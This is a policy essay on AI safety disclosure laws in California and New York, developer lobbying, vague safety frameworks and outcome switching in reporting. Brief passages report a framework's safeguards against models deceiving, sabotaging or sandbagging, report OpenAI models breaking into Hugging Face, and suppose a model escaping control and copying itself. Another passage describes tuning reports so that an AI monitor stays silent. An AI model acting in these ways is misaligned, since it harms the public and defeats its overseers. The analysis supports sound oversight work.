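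That change appeared on 5 September. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and Wiener's staff said they could not answer questions about who had been involved. A spokesman said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry association. The San Francisco Public Press later requested records and received letters to other committees but no communications with Wiener's office, which the Legislature may lawfully withhold. The committee's analysis lists the narrower incident definition among the concessions to opponents, but who proposed requiring death or injury is unknown.

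Firms also influenced which developers California's AI safety bill covered, and may have influenced which other rules could satisfy it. The committee took the original revenue threshold of $100 million from a proposal by Anthropic, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as described in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Californians would then have lost most of the public text, because the Code does not require developers to publish their frameworks in full. The September bill did not mention the Code, and it let the state accept federal rules only if they were at least as strict. OpenAI may have prompted the clause on federal rules, but many others also wanted a single national standard.

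Legislators rejected other requests, including sixty days to correct violations and a focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They also had good reason to consult the firms, because developers know what a test can measure and which details would help a thief. Wiener wrote to several of them asking for suggestions. Their expertise justifies hearing a developer's view on stolen weights, but not leaving the public unable to find out what the developer said.

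### New York adopts California's text

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined reportable incidents more broadly. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill required developers to report within 72 hours any actual critical harm, or certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of it. These events included theft of a model and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

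In December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the bill's sponsors a copy with the whole text crossed out. The replacement followed SB 53 nearly word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After negotiations, Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would pass an agreed amendment the following year.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares versions of the bill. The sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Governor Hochul's draft had lengthened to 15 days. The final law drops the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk and leaves out distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. It also replaces the early-warning events with California's definition, which covers stolen weights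 only if the theft results in death or injury. The law adds a required report at each release and a regulator with power to require further disclosures.

A representative of Tech:NYC, New York City's technology association, told The New York Times that it wanted the bill to look more like California's (Dayen, The American Prospect). The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied for the same change. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for "reducing patchwork policy". A company that reports in both states does save effort if the requirements match.

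Still, the industry's requests may not fully explain Hochul's draft. Sources told Lapowsky (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) that the draft went further than Tech:NYC had sought, and that the association had preferred some of the original wording. Campaign money is even weaker evidence of industry influence. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, held fundraisers for Hochul, but so did Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, who raised $250,000. Hochul's office said that donations do not affect government decisions.

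Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). More precise definitions of the early-warning events would have met that objection, so it did not require removing them.

A state that copies another state's text also adopts decisions that nobody in the copying state has publicly defended. The injury requirement entered California's bill, with no named author, a week before the final votes. Three months later it was part of Hochul's proposal in New York.

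### Rules with a public drafting record

The European Commission published three drafts of its Code of Practice between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. Hundreds of participants commented, but providers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that providers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks to consider, which made it easier for providers to leave it out of their reports. The drafts do not identify who asked for the change, and the providers' special access does not prove that they used it to seek this change.

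American federal agencies have to leave a better trail. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and responds to the significant ones when it issues the final version. The Securities and Exchange Commission did this for its rule on cyberattacks. Its 2022 proposal would have required a company to report, within four business days of finding an incident material:

- when the company discovered the incident, and whether it was continuing;
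- the incident's nature and scope;
- whether anyone had stolen, altered or misused data;
- the effect on the company's operations;
- whether the company had fixed the problem or was working on it.

The final rule, from July 2023, kept the four-day deadline but cut the required disclosures to the "material aspects" of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the business. In the accompanying release, *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), the Commission explained that it was dropping the separate items on whether the incident was continuing, whether data had been compromised and whether the company had fixed the problem. Commenters had warned that such details could help attackers, and the Commission wanted reports to focus on the incident's effect on the company.

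The security argument is persuasive for an ongoing attack, since disclosing an open vulnerability can prompt others to exploit it, but less so for stolen data, because the thief already knows what was taken. The proposal would have required a company to say whether its data had been stolen. Under the final rule, the company first decides whether the theft is a material aspect of the incident.

Anyone can make this criticism because the proposal, the comments and the Commission's reply are all public. Publication forced the Commission to explain why it removed the items, though it did not prevent their removal. A legislature could similarly publish each request to change the wording of a disclosure bill, with the requester's name and reason. This would take staff time, and some lobbyists would switch to phone calls. Some engineers might speak less freely about their employers' weaknesses.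 A confidential annex could protect technical details while the request stayed public.

### Promises that a firm writes for itself

A developer can shape its legal standard without lobbying, because lawmakers can write its voluntary practices into law. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and other developers already did.

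The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which signalled attention to the law whether or not they changed who was hired or promoted. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of compliance. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* similarly criticizes SB 53 for requiring companies to say what they are doing but not to prove that it works.

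SB 53 does go further than this comparison suggests, because a large developer that breaks its framework breaks the law. But making promises enforceable could weaken them. The argument has four premises:

1. The law punishes a developer for breaking its framework but requires little of what the framework promises.
2. An official can prove the breach of a precise promise more easily than the breach of a vague one.
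3. A breach is costly enough that a developer wants to avoid it.
4. The developer gains little from being precise.

If all four hold, a developer's lawyers will make its promises vaguer once the law enforces them.

California's law fits the first premise fairly well, but legislators considered wording that would have undermined that premise. The July bill would have required developers to state what they would do when a model reached each threshold, and auditors to list any part of the framework too unclear for anyone to judge compliance. According to the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act as first introduced would have required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had kept to its protocol. Neither state enacted these provisions.

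A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose a developer promises to run 120 virology questions before every release, with web search and ten attempts at each. If its engineers run only 110, it has broken the promise. If it had promised only "appropriate biological testing", the same shortcut would not break the promise, and a much bigger one probably wouldn't either.

Fines alone do not make the third premise convincing. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a developer had a one-in-ten chance of breaking a promise at a given release, and the Attorney General would pursue one breach in five, the expected fine would be at most $20,000. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would have little reason to rewrite its safety policy to avoid that. Bad publicity also matters, and lawsuits after an accident could cost far more. Transformer points out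 that courts could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A precise policy can reassure business customers and guide the developer's staff. It is also less binding than it looks, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. It could promise the 120 questions this year and replace them with a better test next year. But such a change invites questions, which a developer can avoid by keeping its policy vague from the start.

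Published frameworks give only mixed support to the conclusion. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. It added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The edit could be a response to competition but not to enforcement under SB 53, which California had not yet enacted.

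A clearer effect of the law is that firms have started writing separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, citing competition from other developers as a main reason. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match Californian and European requirements. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

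A firm with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one it presents as its legal framework. Having two also makes it harder to know which promises an official can enforce. But OpenAI's new document was more specific than the old one in one respect. It included risk tiers for the four risks that the final EU Code requires providers to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Outsiders could check this scheme, which suggests that liability does not always make firms write vaguely.

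### The Midas Project's allegations

Outsiders did check. The Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking each of the two documents.

The first accusation came in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

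OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said that a developer needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it gave the same reading in the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinion that the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another co-sponsor of SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

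The ambiguity helped OpenAI, whichever reading is better. Before the release, readers could take the framework to promise safeguards for any model with high cyber capability. Once OpenAI had such a model, it could adopt the less demanding reading, which relied on a condition that only OpenAI could assess. Courts often interpret an unclear standard contract against the company that wrote it. A disclosure law could treat frameworks the same way, or require a developer to settle unclear conditions before it releases a model. But a cautious developer might then promise less, so such a rule would also need a minimum list of promises.

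The second accusation, in September 2026, concerned the newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in the four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in that framework. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

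OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align" with the law.

If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out, it may have failed to summarise its results at release, as the law requires. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened. OpenAI's reply suggests a third possibility, that the document mostly explains existing practice and promises little beyond it. The loose verb "approaches" in the enacted text permits that reading. The July version of SB 53 would have made it harder to support by requiring each release report to state whether the model had reached a danger threshold and what the developer had done about it.

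The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on either accusation is public. A lawyer advising any developer could conclude that vague wording is safer than specific wording, since OpenAI's unclear wording gave it a defence in February and its specific tiers left it with an awkward gap in September. OpenAI's next edits to its frameworks may be a better test of the vagueness argument than anything so far.

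### When a developer asks for stricter rules

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had declined to support a year earlier. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without triggering the state's disclosure rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposed changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. No other major laboratory had yet asked for changes to the law.

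Some readers took this as sincere. Calvin welcomed the specific proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, but he called OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Others saw an advantage for OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he added that the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same point in 2025, when it opposed state rules on the ground that young firms often cannot absorb compliance costs that large firms can.

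Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. How far a monitoring duty would do this depends on which developers it covers. If it applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, most start-ups would be exempt. If it applied to every frontier developer, a small company training its first large model would bear the cost before it had much income.

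The request also carried little risk for OpenAI, because it came in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to act on it. The law remains unchanged. A self-interested firm can still propose a good rule, and this one would have closed a real gap. Its main limitation is its wording, which covers conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face break-in closely, but it would miss a model that escaped its developer's control and copied itself to rented servers without compromising anyone's confidential data.

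## Long reports with little specific content

Readers of a safety report can miss an important fact because the report is too long, is too hard to read, or leaves the fact out. Complaints about boilerplate often confuse these problems. Boilerplate is standard wording that would be equally true of almost any firm, and it need not be long or difficult. For example, every AI developer could publish the sentence "Our models may sometimes produce harmful content", which is seven fairly simple words.

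### Measuring length, difficulty and specificity

Researchers measure length by counting words or, more crudely, by the size of the computer file. For difficulty they have mostly used the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

By convention, a Gunning Fog readability score of 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or more is unreadable. A program can measure specificity by counting names, dates and amounts, and can find boilerplate by searching for phrases that recur in most other firms' reports.

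The table applies three of these measures to the two imaginary virology reports from the first section, which describe the same test.

| | Vague version | Informative version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 88 |
| Fog index | about 14 | about 7 |
| Numbers written in figures | 0 | 7 |

The vague version is shorter and has an acceptable Fog score, so it would meet both a word limit and a readability requirement. Counting the figures in each version does distinguish them, but a developer could easily cheat by adding the date of the test and the number of experts while still leaving out the test score.

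### What company filings show

In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted plain English rules for share prospectuses, partly because companies could use vague language to hide bad news. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, looked for signs of this in annual reports. Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Their average Fog score, which is higher for text that is harder to read, was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of Wall Street Journal editorials. Half the reports were longer than 23,000 words, excluding tables.

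Companies with lower earnings wrote reports that were harder to read, but the difference was tiny. Moving a company from the 25th to the 75th percentile of earnings lowered its Fog score by about 0.05, while the middle half of all reports ranged from 18.4 to 20.2. The difference in length was easier to notice. Reports from loss-making companies were about 20% longer than those from otherwise similar profitable ones, which would add about 4,700 words to a typical report, though Li also calls this effect small.

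The result was stronger for how long profits lasted. Among profitable companies, those with a Fog score of 20.2 rather than 18.4 carried over about five cents less of each dollar of profit to the next year. The pattern was stronger where managers held more unexercised stock options, and so had more to gain from keeping the share price up. This fits the idea that managers use difficult language to obscure that good results will not last.

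A more innocent explanation is that some events are harder to describe. A one-off profit from selling a factory, for example, may take longer sentences to explain than steady sales of soap. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, weighs several alternatives to deliberate concealment, and a later review, *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, notes that researchers still struggle to separate difficult language from other sources of complexity. If managers were trying to fool investors, they do not seem to have succeeded. Li found no link between readability and share returns over the next four years, and called the benefit to managers a puzzle.

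Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, objected to the Fog index, a readability formula based on sentence length and complex words. It counts "company", "operations" and "management" as complex, although readers of company filings would not struggle with them. They considered sentence length a reasonable measure but hard to calculate accurately in these documents, and recommended file size instead. After larger filings, share prices were more volatile and analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate and more varied, even when adjusted for other differences between companies. They advised the Securities and Exchange Commission to focus less on style and more on concise writing, though they rejected simple page limits.

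Li's figures also give some reason to doubt rules about style. The typical Fog score fell after the plain English rules but rose above its old level after 2002, and reports grew longer throughout.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, traced most of the increase in the length of annual reports to new disclosure requirements, including the duty to describe risk factors. Over the same period, the reports became less specific and contained more boilerplate and repetition. Legislators who respond to vague AI reports by requiring more sections may find that the new sections are vague too.

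Compulsory risk factors still contained useful information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that investors took this into account. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured specificity by counting names, amounts and other specific details. Share prices reacted more to filings with more specific risk factors, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better. Specific wording may not have caused the whole price reaction, because companies with real news probably have more details to give.

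*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each filing with the same company's earlier one. Most companies reuse most of their text. Those that changed it a lot had lower share returns over the following months, which suggests that many of the changes reflected bad news. Yet share prices barely moved when the filings came out, apparently because most investors did not compare the two documents, though both were public. Readers of AI safety documents have less money at stake and may be even less likely to check.

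### A standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a detailed standard for what an AI developer should include when it reports a test. STREAM is short for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, that relate to chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups, under which a developer should give:

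- the danger that the test relates to, the scores that would count for or against it, and a sample question with an answer;
- the number of questions, and how people or software wrote, checked and marked them;
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the model's best performance;
- average or best scores, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions;
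- how human experts scored on the same test, or why such a comparison would not make sense;
- the developer's conclusion about risk, what results would have changed it, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A grader gives half a point if the report meets the minimum for a criterion and a full point if it also meets all or most of the criterion's other requirements. For the sample question criterion, the minimum is one question with an answer, and a full point also requires the developer to state whether the question is typical of the test.

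McCaslin and colleagues tried to make superficial compliance hard. They ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the developer built the test. A developer can leave out sensitive details and still earn the points if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, sees those details and provides a statement for the report.

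Even the informative virology report would lose points, because it gives no sample question, expert score or margin of error. The missing margin of error matters a lot because the model fell only six answers short of the threshold. If the 120 questions are a random sample of the questions someone might ask, the 95% margin of error is about ten questions either way. The developer therefore can't be confident that the model's underlying ability is below the threshold, though the report's exact figures might lead a casual reader to assume it is.

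STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could earn every point by carefully describing a useless test. However, a biologist who read that description would have a good chance of noticing that the test was useless.

### How AI developers' documents score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 23 criteria once alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, are merged. For its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or a description of the results that would have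 changed its conclusions.

Some of the gaps could mislead readers. On a version of a virology test that asked for a single correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

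The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests. On the other three, the scores were close enough that the difference might be due to chance. The experts had faced a harder version of one test. A reader who saw only the original chart would have learned that Gemini was improving, but not that it was already at about expert level.

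These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and their writers did not yet have STREAM. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so the scores are a poor guide to the system cards of late 2026.

The broadest measure of disclosure is the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics from training data to energy use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

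Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that scored lowest. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index fell from 74% to 30%.

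The total score is also a weak guide to safety reporting, because only five of the index's 100 indicators are in its section on risks. Companies tended to report that they had tested for risks but gave limited information about how. Outsiders usually could not have repeated the tests.

Boilerplate is easier to find in the model cards of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face. Almost all had a card, and 75% had fields about safety. But developers often filled these with a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what they had tested or when the safeguards failed.

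Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card used. Under the unravelling argument, developers would document their models better if users rewarded it, and this result shows no sign that users do. Counting terms is a crude measure, though, since a developer can raise the count by mentioning bioweapons in a disclaimer.

### Rewriting a vague promise

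Frontier AI frameworks have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 43% for the transparency of its test results. The developer does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it deploys a model. But it says "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level (its term for a danger threshold) and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It adds the condition that sharing will help to make frontier AI safe.

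An official would find it almost impossible to show that the developer had broken this promise. A version that an official could check might read:

> Within 72 hours of concluding that a model has reached a critical capability level, we will send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services the test scores, the threshold, the safeguards in place and a list of unfinished tests. If we leave anything out, we will tell the office what and why. We will publish the date of this report in the model's system card.

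| Original wording | What it lets the developer do | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "aim to share" | Share nothing, having aimed to | "will send" |
| "relevant information" | Choose what to send | Four listed items |
| "appropriate government authorities" | Choose who receives it | A named office |
| No deadline | Wait | 72 hours |
| "unmitigated and material risk" | Decide that its safeguards are good enough | Reaching the level is sufficient |
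| Sharing must help safety | Decide that it would not help | Removed |

A drawback of the new version is that the office's staff would have to read reports about models whose safeguards work well. The developer also keeps some discretion, because the deadline starts only when it concludes that the model has reached the level. New York's "reasonable belief" wording for incident reports would work here too.

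Few developers would volunteer for a promise this easy to break, so the wording would have to come from the law or a regulator.

### Fixed fields, explicit gaps and marked changes

A regulator could give every developer the same form, so that a missing test result would show up as an empty field. Without a standard form, similar information ends up in different places. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them. A reader looking for a test result therefore has to search the whole document before concluding that it is missing.

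Disclosure fields need to require specific answers, such as a number or a yes or no. A company can respond to "describe your elicitation" with a paragraph of boilerplate, but "number of attempts per question" requires a number. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) suggests another useful field, which asks whether the results came from a different version of the model than the one released. The machine-readable format that Illinois will require does not help with this, because companies can still fill it with vague sentences.

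A fixed form has two main drawbacks. First, tests change quickly, and a field for the number of questions makes little sense when the test is a week-long simulated cyberattack. A regulator would need to revise the form often and keep an open field for dangers that nobody anticipated. Second, a form can make reports even longer, as new requirements did with annual reports, unless it replaces some existing text. The extra work for developers seems modest, since McCaslin and colleagues needed only a few sentences for many of their criteria when they wrote their own examples.

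Empty fields can also be ambiguous. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) presents a short template and completes it for three models using public information. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, every field under safety evaluations contains "N.A". A reader can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests or ran some and didn't publish the results.

Dhar and colleagues could not settle that from public documents, but a developer filling in its own form could. The form should therefore offer separate answers for "not tested", "tested but withheld, for this reason", "does not apply" and "none", which would fit, for example, a developer that has had no outside evaluators. Under the bans on misleading statements, a false answer about catastrophic risk would be much easier to challenge than silence. If answering "not tested" could show an attacker where a developer's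 safeguards are likely to be weak, the developer could give that answer only to the regulator.

*Lazy Prices* supports a different remedy, requiring every developer to publish a marked comparison with the previous version of its framework. Under the American laws, readers may still have to find the altered words themselves, and the developer judges which changes are material enough to publish. A marked comparison would show every change, including those the developer thought too small to mention. It would take almost no effort, because word processors can produce one automatically.

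A developer could defeat a requirement to mark changes by rewriting the whole document, so that everything appears as new. A short table of commitments, with the old and new wording side by side, would be harder to evade. System cards could similarly give the previous model's score on the same test. Developers might leave outdated text alone to avoid drawing attention to it, but the yearly review that the laws already require should limit this.

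### Reports for machine readers

Language models can read thousands of pages quickly and cheaply, so long or difficult reports are less of an obstacle. They can compare two versions of a framework, or find the one sentence about elicitation in a 200-page system card. In 2025, Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for companies' disclosures. The agents helped, but the researchers still had to review everything the agents found. Models have improved greatly since then, and investors or regulators who use them should miss fewer changes than the investors in *Lazy Prices* did.

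No model can recover a test score the developer left out. A careless summary might also make a vague report sound better than it is by turning "the results did not indicate that the model had reached our threshold" into "the model is below the threshold". The original statement would be true even if the test was too weak to show anything.

Companies also adapt their filings to the software that reads them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies expecting more automated readers made their filings easier for software to process. After Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative financial words in 2011, which many analysts built into their software, these companies also began to avoid those words. Software then rated their filings as more positive whether or not the business had improved.

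AI developers could do this more effectively, because they build the models that many readers will use. A developer could ask its own model which sentences in a draft system card might worry a regulator, and reword them until the model flagged none. A regulator that used a language model to judge a report's general tone or openness would be easy to fool this way. It would be safer to check whether the report gives the number of attempts, because a developer can't pass that check with softer wording. It has to supply a number, and it risks breaking the law if the number is false.

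## Changing what is measured after the results are known

Even if a form has a field for every test condition, a developer can look at its results before deciding which test the form will describe. In the virology example, the developer set the danger threshold at 70%, or 84 correct answers out of 120. If the model got 86, the developer could decide that twelve of the questions it got right were too easy to count. It could then fill in the form with only true numbers and still report a score of 74 out of 108, or 69%, which is below the threshold.

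Medical researchers call this outcome switching. A trial's plan names a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, but the published article reports a different one without saying so. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review from November 2026, lists several ways to do this. Researchers can omit the planned primary outcome, add a new one, swap the planned one with a secondary outcome, or measure it at a different time.

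Researchers can properly change their plan during a trial, for example to adopt a better way of measuring pain, as long as their article explains the change. They may also search their data for patterns that nobody predicted, which is called exploratory analysis. Many good ideas start this way, but honest researchers label such a pattern as a lead for the next study to test. In outcome switching, researchers present the pattern as though they had been looking for it all along.

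The label matters because chance can often produce an impressive result. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Consider a trial that measures 20 independent outcomes of a drug with no effect. Each outcome has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Researchers who choose an outcome afterwards could therefore report a success 64% of the time, compared with 5% if they had named one outcome in advance. Real outcomes tend to move together, since patients in less pain also sleep better, so the true figure is usually lower than 64% but still well above 5%.

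### What trial registers revealed

The journal editors' registration rule of 2005 was meant to prevent researchers from changing what they measure after seeing the results. According to NEJM Clinician, a registration states the primary and secondary outcomes, when the researchers will assess them, and the study's design and funder. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal requirement for many trials of drugs and medical devices.

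Before trial registers existed, outsiders could rarely see a trial's plan. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained protocols from the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which had kept those of the trials they approved in 1994 and 1995. They compared 102 protocols with the articles that followed. Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome, 51 had changed, added or dropped at least one, and none of the articles mentioned it. They also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents showed unreported outcomes in all 42 cases.

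Whether researchers changed their primary outcomes to get better results is less clear. Among the 51 trials, the changes favoured significant results in 16 and nonsignificant ones in 14. In the rest, the changes pointed both ways or the team could not tell which results they favoured. Chan and colleagues suggest several innocent explanations, including vague protocols and measurements that turned out to be impossible. Their evidence of bias is stronger for how completely articles reported outcomes. The odds of an outcome being fully reported were 2.4 times as high if it was significant than if it was not. Among outcomes measuring harm, the ratio was 4.7.

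Mathieu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2009, after trial registers had been introduced. They examined 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in 2008. Only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended, and in 46 of those (31%) the published outcome differed from the registered one. The team could determine the direction of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. The drop from 62% to 31% is encouraging, but it doesn't fairly measure the effect of registration, because the Danish study covered other specialties and used full protocols, which contain more detail that an article can contradict.

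### Journals that would not print corrections

Journals should be able to fix discrepancies between an article and its registration if anyone can compare the two. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would do so. For six weeks in late 2015, the team checked every trial in five leading medical journals. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change. The team counted declared changes as correct reporting.

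Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies between the planned and reported outcomes. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labelling them as new. The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average of 150 days.

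*JAMA*'s editors said they would not ordinarily consider letters that "simply note discrepancies with the trial registration". The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, but they had published unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued more convincingly that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because registry entries are often vague or out of date and a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one.

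That is true, but it is a reason to declare a change. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and they stated which two and why in their article.

Each letter asked a journal to correct a trial it had already published, so the letter was partly a complaint about the editors. Critics could find the evidence in a public register, but nobody was responsible for acting on it. An AI register would have the same weakness unless the law required an official to compare the plan with the report.

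### Study 329

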